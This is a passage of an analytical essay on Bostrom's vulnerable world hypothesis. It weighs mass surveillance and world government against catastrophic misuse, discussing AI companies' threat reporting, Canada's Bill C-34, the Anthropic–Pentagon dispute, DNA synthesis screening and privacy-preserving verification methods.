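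The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 35* accepts detention without a criminal charge only in the most exceptional circumstances. The state must show that the particular person poses a present and direct threat that nothing less than detention would address. A statistical score would hardly satisfy that test. Bostrom mentions milder measures, such as keeping suspects away from dangerous equipment or making only people on a watch list wear the tags. These would reduce the harm of a false alarm, but in the example 8 million innocent people would still be on the list.

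### How surveillance changes behaviour

People may also give up lawful activities because they think someone is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data on huge numbers of phone calls and internet users. Researchers could compare what people did online before and after the news.

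The legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent after Edward Snowden's revelations about NSA surveillance in June 2013, while views of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable fall. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so many of the people who stopped reading these articles were probably trying to avoid suspicion rather than abandoning plans for a crime. But interest in the news also rises and falls, and page views cannot show why any one person stopped reading.

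Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller drop, of a few per cent, in Google searches for terms that people had rated as more likely to get someone into trouble with the American government. They studied 282 search terms, at first in 11 countries. The drops may differ in size because the two studies measured different activities.

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from that of the news. Elizabeth Stoycheff showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against Islamic State, and reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet. Among people who considered the monitoring justified, the reminder made those whose opinions seemed unpopular less willing to express them. The participants only reported what they would do, so they might behave differently on a real account.

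The closest precedent for watching a whole population is probably East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, had about one informer for every hundred people. Some Stasi district offices recruited many more informers than others, so Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared places on either side of internal district borders. Where there had been more spying, people trusted strangers less and earned less long after the Stasi was gone. The Stasi also punished people for what it learned, so the study measures the combined effects of surveillance and repression.

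Bostrom suggests that effective surveillance might create more trust between strangers, because fewer could get away with crimes. The East German evidence suggests the opposite, although an AI system that reported only preparations for mass murder would be very different from a neighbour who reported jokes about the government. Nobody has measured how people behave after years of wearing a camera. If the effect resembled the fall in Wikipedia reading, it would make some doctors and scientists more cautious about learning about the dangers the system was meant to prevent.

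### When should an AI company call the police?

AI companies already screen private conversations for signs of violence. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account and staff had then reviewed it. They banned the user eight months before the shooting but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning".

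In a very small case of displacement, the attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name. O'Leary wrote that the company had since loosened its criteria, so a conversation no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time, and that OpenAI would report the original account if it found that account today.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it "looks like" OpenAI could have prevented the killings (Joannou, 2026). A warning would have given the police a chance to act, but it is not clear what they could have done. The attack was still eight months away, and reviewers had seen no imminent plan that would obviously justify an arrest.

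OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's present procedure. Software scans users' conversations and behaviour, and trained staff examine the accounts it flags. They refer the most worrying cases for more detailed investigation, and the company notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others. As in Bostrom's panopticon, software reviews first and people second, but the procedure covers only what people type into one company's product.

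OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company did not publish how many were justified. If a service scanned its 800 million users with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate and reported everyone it flagged, the police would receive the names of about 800,000 innocent people. Human review and a high threshold greatly reduce that number, but they also increase the chance of missing someone, as OpenAI's reviewers did in June 2025.

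The company reports far more often when illegal content is easier to recognise. In the first half of 2026 it sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. American companies must report such material when they find it, and software can recognise known images by comparing them with a database. Comparison with a database can't show whether a violent fantasy is a plan, a story or a cry for help.

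In the same six months, governments made 146 requests for the content of users' conversations and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI made more referrals than that on its own initiative in just three months. If that pattern is typical, the police learn about users' chats more often because the company reports them than because an official requests them.

### Canada's attempt to write a rule

After the shooting, Canadian ministers told OpenAI to improve its reporting quickly or face legislation, The Logic reported. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a professor of cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, supported considering a legal duty to report but called reporting every suspicion "just not workable". She wanted the government to define the threshold for reporting very narrowly.

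Bill C-34, which the Parliament of Canada is considering, does not set such a threshold for chatbots. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. The company must also disclose its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how many times it has notified them. It can therefore comply without reporting anyone, as long as it discloses that it has no criteria. The government could add measures for such emergencies by regulation. Geist (2026) criticises the bill in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* for leaving dozens of important issues to future regulations.

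Civil-liberties campaigners think the disclosure rule will still increase reporting. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the rule will encourage companies to hand over sensitive chats, which the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. A company that discloses few reports might fear blame after the next attack, while users it wrongly reports may never find out. Publishing the numbers would let outsiders see whether reports were rising, but not how many concerned innocent people, unless the police also published what they found.

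Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression, liberty and protection against unreasonable searches among the constitutional rights the bill affects. Under Canadian law, a search power must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. That test is easier to apply to a police demand for one person's messages than to a company that scans everyone's messages and decides for itself what to pass on.

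Canadian authorities have also had to pursue a company based in another country. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press reported in October that OpenAI had challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case.

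As of 5 December 2026, a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on Bill C-34 and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Much of the debate concerns a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of online hate. For now, each AI company decides when a conversation is worrying enough to report.

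## Would the powers needed be more dangerous than the misuse?

A government able to stop nearly every attempt at mass destruction could turn the same cameras and police against strikers, journalists or an opposition party. Several critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis think this could be the greater danger, though they disagree about much else. Some want technology to advance faster, while others would ban the most dangerous kinds.

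### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that he had yet to see data showing a rise in the harm that small groups do with guns, bombs, germs, hacking or similar means. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by how deadly they were for their price. Nuclear weapons were about level with the AK-47 rifle by that measure. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams.

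The lack of a trend is reassuring about gradual change, but it is weak evidence about sudden discoveries. Someone extrapolating from bomb damage up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima. Hanson also wrote before AI models could help an amateur with laboratory work.

Hanson also objects to Bostrom's method. Bostrom writes that he will discuss "almost nothing" of the possible downsides of surveillance and global governance, because people already know them well. Hanson replies that anyone searching for new benefits of stronger government should also search for new harms. He worries that "bad cases make bad law", since it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against one that calls for less. He does not oppose governance, and wants to improve it so that people can gain its benefits without the harms.

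Defenders of liberty and technological progress add that inventions also remove dangers. Better vaccines and air filters would make an engineered virus less deadly, and a society where many people research freely should find them sooner. An authority that slows a whole field may delay the protection along with the weapon. Bans also work best on people who are willing to obey them, so a ban on a cheap way of enriching uranium would be more likely to stop power companies than a government that wanted a bomb.

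This argument depends on the protection arriving in time. Researchers designed the first covid-19 vaccines within weeks, but Western regulators did not authorise one until December 2020, when the official death toll was already about 1.5 million. Freedom to do research speeds up design much more than it speeds up testing and manufacture.

### States have killed far more people than terrorists

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists the worst atrocities of twentieth-century totalitarian states, including the Holocaust, the Ukrainian famine and China's Great Leap Forward. Together they killed tens of millions, and perhaps more than 100 million. By comparison, the START database records 546 known deaths from attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials between 1990 and 2024. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth of the population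 in less than four years. A world government that caused the deaths of the same share of its population would exceed Bostrom's own threshold for the devastation of civilization, which is 15 per cent.

These numbers come from a period when small groups had weak weapons, and the vulnerable world hypothesis is about what happens if they get strong ones. The numbers still show that a government with great power over its people can itself be a catastrophe.

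Bostrom suggests in a note that rulers who might kill much of their own population usually hold back because the killing would start revolts and wreck the economy. An AI police force could suppress the revolts, and robots could replace the workers. He adds that such rulers would have less reason to kill, since they would already be secure and rich. That is limited comfort, because the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge killed for ideological reasons as well as to stay in power.

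The people who guard a dangerous technology may misuse it. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before any trial. The National Security Agency's inspector general reported in 2013 that the agency had confirmed 12 cases of deliberate misuse of its surveillance powers in ten years, several by employees who spied on partners or former partners. A worldwide camera system would also record the dangerous techniques it was supposed to stop, so whoever controlled the recordings could learn them.

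*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the main creators of catastrophic hazards are often the same armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that control surveillance. Surveillance of the public would not restrain them. Bostrom's sketch of global governance includes the option of a world institution that keeps nuclear weapons in case a country tries to build its own.

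### What if the whole world had one government?

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), the law professor Craig Lerner argues that humanity is safer divided. He draws on the Bible story in which people who share one language build a tower to heaven, and God scatters them. Lerner questions the assumption that a global threat needs a global government. He thinks national leaders answer to their citizens more directly than international bodies do, and that separate and even competing states provide redundancy, so that one authority's mistake does not become everyone's. He also fears a global ruler who has modern technology and believes they are saving mankind.

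Having many separate governments makes a worldwide tyranny much less likely if they fail independently. Suppose the world has ten blocs, each with a 20 per cent chance of falling under a tyranny this century. The chance that all ten do is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, whereas a single world government with the same risk would have a 20 per cent chance of taking away everyone's freedom. The blocs would not really be independent, though, since fascism and communism both spread from country to country. Having many governments also makes a plague harder to control, because one careless country can expose all the others to a pathogen.

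The economist Bryan Caplan gives a reason to expect a world tyranny to last. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), he examined what might let a totalitarian government survive indefinitely. Such governments have tended to soften when a new generation of leaders took over, as the Soviet Union did under Mikhail Gorbachev. Caplan explains in *What the Future Holds* that a totalitarian state with free neighbours falls dangerously far behind unless it lets its future leaders see the outside world, but what they see can destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no free neighbours, so Caplan regards any move towards one as the main political danger.

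People also could not escape a worldwide authority by moving to another country. Around three million East Germans moved to the West before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* argues that a world government would be dangerous partly because nobody could "vote with their feet" against it.

In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan quoted his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He called this a guess and wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. Apart from nuclear war, the other disasters in the book containing his chapter did not scare him either. He was particularly concerned that exaggerated fears of doomsday would persuade people to accept a world government.

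Bostrom accepts much of this. He warns that a world order could have a "single point of failure", and that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. But his argument requires only a narrower authority than the one Lerner and Caplan describe. It would have to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies, but could leave taxes, schools and most laws to individual countries. A treaty body with inspectors, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, has far less power than a world government. However, a body able to overrule the United States or China on weapons would also be strong enough to overrule them on other subjects.

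World government could also prevent some killing by states. Bostrom counts preventing wars between states, such as the two world wars, among its benefits. A single authority would reduce the danger of such wars but increase the danger of a government attacking its own people.

### Do emergency powers end with the emergency?

Governments often respond to a disaster by taking new powers, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act became part of the legal basis for the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In Germany, the decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of 1933 stayed in force until the Nazis' defeat in 1945. Egypt's 1981 state of emergency lasted until 2012.

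Cremer and Kemp think that the threat of human extinction would be the perfect excuse for such measures. Nuclear weapons are their main example. The fear of a sudden Soviet attack led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear war. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead within 25 minutes.

Some emergency powers end when the laws granting them expire. Most of Britain's main covid-19 law expired after two years, and the section of the Patriot Act that officials had used to collect phone records in bulk lapsed in 2020 when Congress did not renew it. Expiry dates are a weaker safeguard when the danger is permanent. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, people would not forget how to make them, so there would always be a reason to renew the powers.

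Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters, which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for how severe each disaster was. The powers may not have caused the deaths, since a government that is coping badly may use more emergency powers.

As a remedy, they want the public to deliberate democratically about which risks to take, and they argue that the small group of researchers who study human extinction holds unusual moral views. They also ask why these researchers so rarely propose stopping a dangerous technology altogether. A 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, for example, seems to have curtailed research on the technology. But one country's voters could not decide for other countries if the danger would cross borders.

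### Did the critics misread Bostrom?

Cremer and Kemp call preventive policing and widespread surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", but Bostrom writes that he offers no judgement on the overall balance of the arguments, and that saying little about the objections does not mean he thinks them weak. He lists many of the dangers himself. Surveillance could help despots survive a rebellion, and people who believe that everything is on the record might become bland and timid. He adds that stronger policing or global governance could make the world more vulnerable if it produced leaders who took more foolish risks.

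Cremer and Kemp anticipate this defence in a footnote, where they conclude that Bostrom did not intend a harmless thought experiment. They note that he published the paper in a policy journal and then presented the idea on a podcast, in a magazine and in a TED talk with more than 2.5 million views. The paper also opens with a list of policy implications, one of which is that a general ability to deal with easy mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

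That sentence describes what a complete solution would need but does not recommend building one, so the critics are wrong about what Bostrom concluded. They have a point about the likely effect, though. He spends many pages on the case for these powers and a few paragraphs on the case against them. An official who wanted to justify a surveillance programme could quote the list and leave out the caveats.

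Bostrom responds to the fear of abuse by saying that his argument supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. This limit would exclude most political repression, because a large opposition party has too many supporters for almost everyone to condemn it. It would protect small minorities much less well, because almost everyone can condemn an act that is not dangerous. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, for example, 98 per cent of Nigerians said that society should not accept homosexuality.

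A better limit would name specific acts, such as making a listed pathogen without a licence. But somebody has to update the list as technology changes, and a government that controlled both the list and the cameras could add to it.

### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, because a dangerous discovery might leave no time to build it. He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes an objection from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined a country with compulsory cameras in every home that officials could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might follow the law scrupulously for many years, but the cameras would be difficult to remove and would be a powerful weapon for any later government that panicked or turned malicious.

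Much simpler records have been misused in a similar way. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns kept careful population registers that included people's religion. The clerks who designed the registers did not intend them for persecution, but after Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used them to find Jews, and about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust.

Even a small annual risk that someone seizes control of the system adds up. If the risk is 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of it happening within a century is about 18 per cent. If the chance that the world will need the system is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance over the same century is about 10 per cent. A standby system could therefore be more likely to be seized than needed, though swapping the two annual figures would reverse that result.

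Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent parties must give permission before it works, and so that each official sees only the information they need. He admits that someone might still subvert a well-meant project during construction, or that a flaw might appear only after years of normal operation. Other governments might also copy the cameras and leave out the safeguards.

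He also replies that waiting has risks of its own. A project that starts in calm times might have better safeguards than one that a frightened government rushes through after an attack. Building early could make tyranny less likely if it prevents the rushed version. This is possible, but it assumes that the safeguards would survive a crisis. The Patriot Act changed surveillance laws that already contained safeguards.

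A standby system can also prevent the first attack only if the authorities learn of the danger beforehand. With easily made nuclear weapons, they might switch it on after losing one city. With a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, they might not learn of the danger until the outbreak. Guarding against that would require cameras that were already running, so the system would lose the main advantage of being on standby.

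### Comparing the two risks

The disagreement can be put as a simple inequality. Suppose surveillance cuts the risk of catastrophe from *a* to *b*, but adds a risk *t* of lasting tyranny. Let *h* be the harm of that tyranny compared with the harm of the catastrophe, so that *h* is 1 if they are equally bad and 0.5 if tyranny is half as bad. Surveillance is worth having only if

a − b > t × h.

The table applies this to two sets of invented numbers, with all the risks measured over a century.

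| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe without surveillance (*a*) | 10% | 3% |
| Risk of catastrophe with surveillance (*b*) | 2% | 1% |
| Added risk of lasting tyranny (*t*) | 5% | 5% |
| Relative harm of tyranny (*h*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Benefit (*a* − *b*) | 8 points | 2 points |
| Cost (*t* × *h*) | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Worth having? | Yes | No |

The two sets differ only in how dangerous the world is to begin with and how much of that danger surveillance removes. The answer can also change with how bad people think tyranny is. In the first set, surveillance stops being worthwhile once *h* exceeds 1.6.

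The value of *h* depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. Many people would think human extinction is worse than tyranny, because a tyranny might one day end. But civilization could recover from a disaster that only just reached Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold, and someone might reasonably think a thousand years of totalitarian rule over everyone would be worse than that.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Caplan's 5 per cent covers a thousand years and every route to world tyranny, so it is not an estimate of *t*, which is only the risk that surveillance adds. Bostrom's argument about rushed projects implies that *t* could be negative, but if surveillance encouraged reckless rulers, *b* could be higher than *a*. The inequality also leaves out what people would lose every day under a well-run system, such as private conversation, so passing the test is necessary but not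 sufficient.

### Whose liberty, and whose security?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised the idea of a balance between liberty and security in his 2003 article *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance*. Politicians often describe such choices this way, as if more of one always meant less of the other. Waldron objected partly because the people who lose liberty are often not the people who gain security. After the September 2001 attacks, American authorities held 762 foreigners on immigration charges as part of their investigation, often for months, while most citizens gave up very little liberty.

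Weighing the security benefits raises the same problem, because a country can spend heavily on the safety of some people and neglect equally deadly threats to others. In *How does a country balance its national security with civil liberties*, the philosopher David McCabe (2022) considered the money and attention that Americans devote to preventing terrorism. He wondered how far his own judgement reflected the fact that he was much more likely to board a plane than to walk through a dangerous neighbourhood of Chicago.

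An engineered pandemic would threaten nearly everyone, so preventing one would benefit people more evenly than airport checks do. The burdens would still be unequal, because biologists, people who read about weapons and members of unpopular groups would probably face most of the false alarms.

Waldron also asks whether a loss of liberty brings any security at all. A government can restrict people to show that it takes a threat seriously, whether or not the restriction works. In 2014 a US government oversight board examined the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Phone records reveal much less than constant video, so the finding does not prove that Bostrom's cameras would fail, but supporters of a new system should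 have to show that it would work.

Waldron observes in *Safety and security* that people define liberty with care but seldom say what they mean by "security". If the word includes safety from one's own government, giving the police more power can reduce security as well as liberty. Other measures, such as locked cockpit doors, improve security while barely reducing liberty. Neither case fits the picture of a scale, in which one side rises only as the other falls. Lawfare's *Against a Crude Balance* notes that this picture tends to reappear just after someone has rejected it, especially in debates about surveillance.

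### AI makes it cheaper to watch people

In 1989 East Germany's Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million people, as well as its informers. At the same ratio, the United States would need almost two million. The cost of so many employees and the need for their cooperation used to limit how closely a government could watch its citizens. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the government in Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. With software that can read messages and watch video, a government needs far fewer employees, so a ruler depends less on their willingness to obey.

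Governments may not need new cameras to monitor people. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has pointed out that the American government can buy information about ordinary people and use AI to piece it together, according to Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*. A person's location on one afternoon reveals little, but a year of locations, purchases and web searches could reveal their religion, illnesses and friends. In the past, an analyst would have needed days to assemble such a file on one person.

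Mass surveillance with AI was one subject of a dispute in 2026 between Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways that existing law did not anticipate.

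On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened either to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to use an emergency production law to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The department said it objected to letting a supplier veto any lawful use, and its demand is not proof that it planned to carry out mass surveillance.

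The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought the designation reasonable, and cited Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

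Anthropic's restrictions were a weak safeguard even while they lasted. They existed only in a contract, and the district court found that the company could not directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. If one company refuses to help with mass surveillance, only a law can stop the government from hiring another.

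## How far can misuse be reduced without watching everyone?

Most people will never order custom-made DNA or need an AI model's help with a dangerous virus. Companies can check the few who do and leave everyone else alone. Governments can also make an attack less harmful, for example by detecting outbreaks early, which hardly requires watching individuals.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A biologist who needs a particular gene usually sends its sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still consider this step, where a digital design becomes physical material, the key chokepoint for stopping misuse.

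A careful DNA supplier uses software to compare each ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and its staff confirm who the customer is. If the software finds a match, a specialist asks why the customer needs the material and whether their institution has approved the work. The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it or report it. Screening an order is easier than judging a suspicious bank payment or a violent chat, because the supplier can compare the order with a list of known dangers.

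In 2006, journalists at the *Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not checked them properly. Leading companies later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders and customers. For years most screening was voluntary, so a company that spent money on it could lose business to competitors that didn't screen.

### The law in the United States, the EU and Britain

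On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The same rule applies to purchases of benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. With limited exceptions, these machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised.

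The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. NIST will now test them by posing as an attacker. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the biologist Drew Endy called the change real progress but said NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories and companies. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that they do 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens. Many suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the private market, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation of this kind.

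| | Position in late 2026 | Who must screen | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy takes full effect in October 2027 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Researchers can lose funding and face a ban of up to five years |
| EU | Proposed law, with adoption expected in 2027 | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue |
| Britain | Guidance published in 2024 | Nobody, because the guidance is voluntary | None |

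In August 2026, Britain was planning tighter controls on the use of AI in gene synthesis, according to Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026).

### What have tests of screening found?

Only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*). This probably overstates the gap in screening, since some companies may screen without announcing it and the big suppliers, which handle many of the orders, commonly screen. Researchers in 15 African countries described little or no screening by the suppliers they used, largely because few of those countries have clear rules.

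Suppliers that do screen have also performed badly. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which researchers posed as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory and ordered genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry consortium. The test shows that a company's promise to screen was a poor guide to what it would ship, but it took place before the new American policy, so it does not show how well verified screening will work.

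AI makes the task harder because a newly designed protein may not resemble anything on the list. Suppliers have updated their software in response, but its performance still varies. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, an experimental Google DeepMind system that puts a hidden mark in proteins designed by AI. A DNA supplier could use the mark to learn where a design came from. But the mark would be missing from proteins designed by people or by AI tools that don't add it.

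*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the funder Sentinel Bio would count as victory by 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers are lax, so that they risk exposure with every order.

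A 72 per cent chance of stopping an order is far below the 99.99 per cent that enforcers might need if every missed attempt succeeded. But most people who received the DNA would probably fail to turn it into a working pathogen, so screening is much more useful as one obstacle among several than as the only one.

### One AI model with two levels of access

AI companies can also check customers before giving them something dangerous. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. The general public can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

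A vaccine researcher and a would-be terrorist might ask the same question about a virus, and a model with the same safeguards for every user must either refuse both or help both. If researchers apply for access, the company can examine their employer and purpose once, instead of guessing from each question.

But an approved organisation can still have untrustworthy employees. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, worked in an army biodefence laboratory. Special access may also get too little scrutiny. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that developers have focused their biological risk tests on the standard public version of a model, and that trusted-access programmes have received less consistent attention. An AI company also can't see what a scientist does with an answer after leaving the chat, whereas a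 DNA supplier at least knows exactly what it has shipped.

Under graded access, the general public also loses some privacy, because safeguards on a public model usually involve software that examines what people ask. Independent researchers and small laboratories in poor countries may also find it harder than famous universities do to get their applications approved.

Checks on cloud customers can be less intrusive. Ansari describes a proposal in which a cloud company counts each customer's hours of chip time and raises a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. The company would not look at the customer's data or code. A customer could still divide the work among several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share their totals.

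Graded access, like chip controls, only delays misuse until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model. Ansari found that controls on the platform around a model can keep working even if someone retrains the model, but a model running on a home computer has no such platform around it.

### How to prove something without revealing it

Companies and governments often resist inspection because inspectors would see secrets as well as violations. Cryptographers have found ways to separate the two.

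Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. Ben takes one in each hand, hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. So if she is right 20 times in a row, Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

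DNA screening uses a related technique. A drug company may not want an outside screening service to see its designs, and the service does not want to hand out a list of the most dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, a Swiss organisation, offers suppliers a free system that protects both. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The supplier's computer converts a piece of the ordered sequence into a number, h.
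2. It disguises the number by raising it to a random secret power, r, and sends hʳ to SecureDNA's servers.
3. The servers raise that number to their own secret power, k, and send back hʳᵏ.
4. The supplier's computer removes r, which leaves hᵏ.
5. A database holds the numbers for dangerous sequences after the same treatment with k. If hᵏ is among them, the system flags the order.

The calculation uses a type of arithmetic that makes it infeasible to work backwards from the result to the secret power, k. Several servers each hold part of k, so no single operator can decode the list. SecureDNA's developers reported in 2024 that they had run the system on 67 million base pairs (the units of a DNA sequence) made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, so it is already in use. But it can't tell whether a customer is honest, and it does nothing about suppliers that don't install it.

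### Can a developer prove how it trained an AI model?

A treaty on AI might limit how much computing power a developer uses, or forbid training on certain data. The developer would want to prove that it had complied without handing its model to a rival. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in 2023. At intervals during training, the chips record a fingerprint of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered it. The developer also keeps a full record of the training. Inspectors later choose some intervals at random, and the developer reruns the training for each. If the new fingerprints match the old ones, the record for those intervals is genuine.

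Random checks are enough because a cheat does not know which intervals the inspectors will choose. If 5 per cent of the record is false, one check has a 95 per cent chance of missing the fraud, but 60 independent checks have only about a 5 per cent chance of all missing it (0.95⁶⁰). To protect the developer's secrets, the repeated calculation would run on a sealed computer that reported only whether the fingerprints matched. Both governments would have to trust that computer, and establishing that trust may be harder than solving the mathematical problem.

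A zero-knowledge proof could avoid the need for a trusted computer, but it takes an enormous amount of calculation. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. A model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times as large and takes many steps to train. Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature tools a treaty would need. Even a perfect proof covers only the training that the developer declares, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

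### Structured transparency

Andrew Trask and colleagues gave the name "structured transparency" to systems that let people use information only for an agreed purpose. For example, a dog that sniffs luggage lets its handler learn whether a bag may contain explosives without seeing the owner's clothes, letters or medicine.

During the covid-19 pandemic, several countries made large-scale use of contact-tracing apps that didn't give the government a map of everyone's movements. Phones with the app exchanged random codes with other phones nearby. A person who tested positive could upload their codes, and every other phone checked for matches by itself. Users learned that they had been near an infected person, but not who it was. Chris Wymant and colleagues estimated that by the end of 2020 the app in England and Wales had prevented about 284,000 cases by one method and about 594,000 by another.

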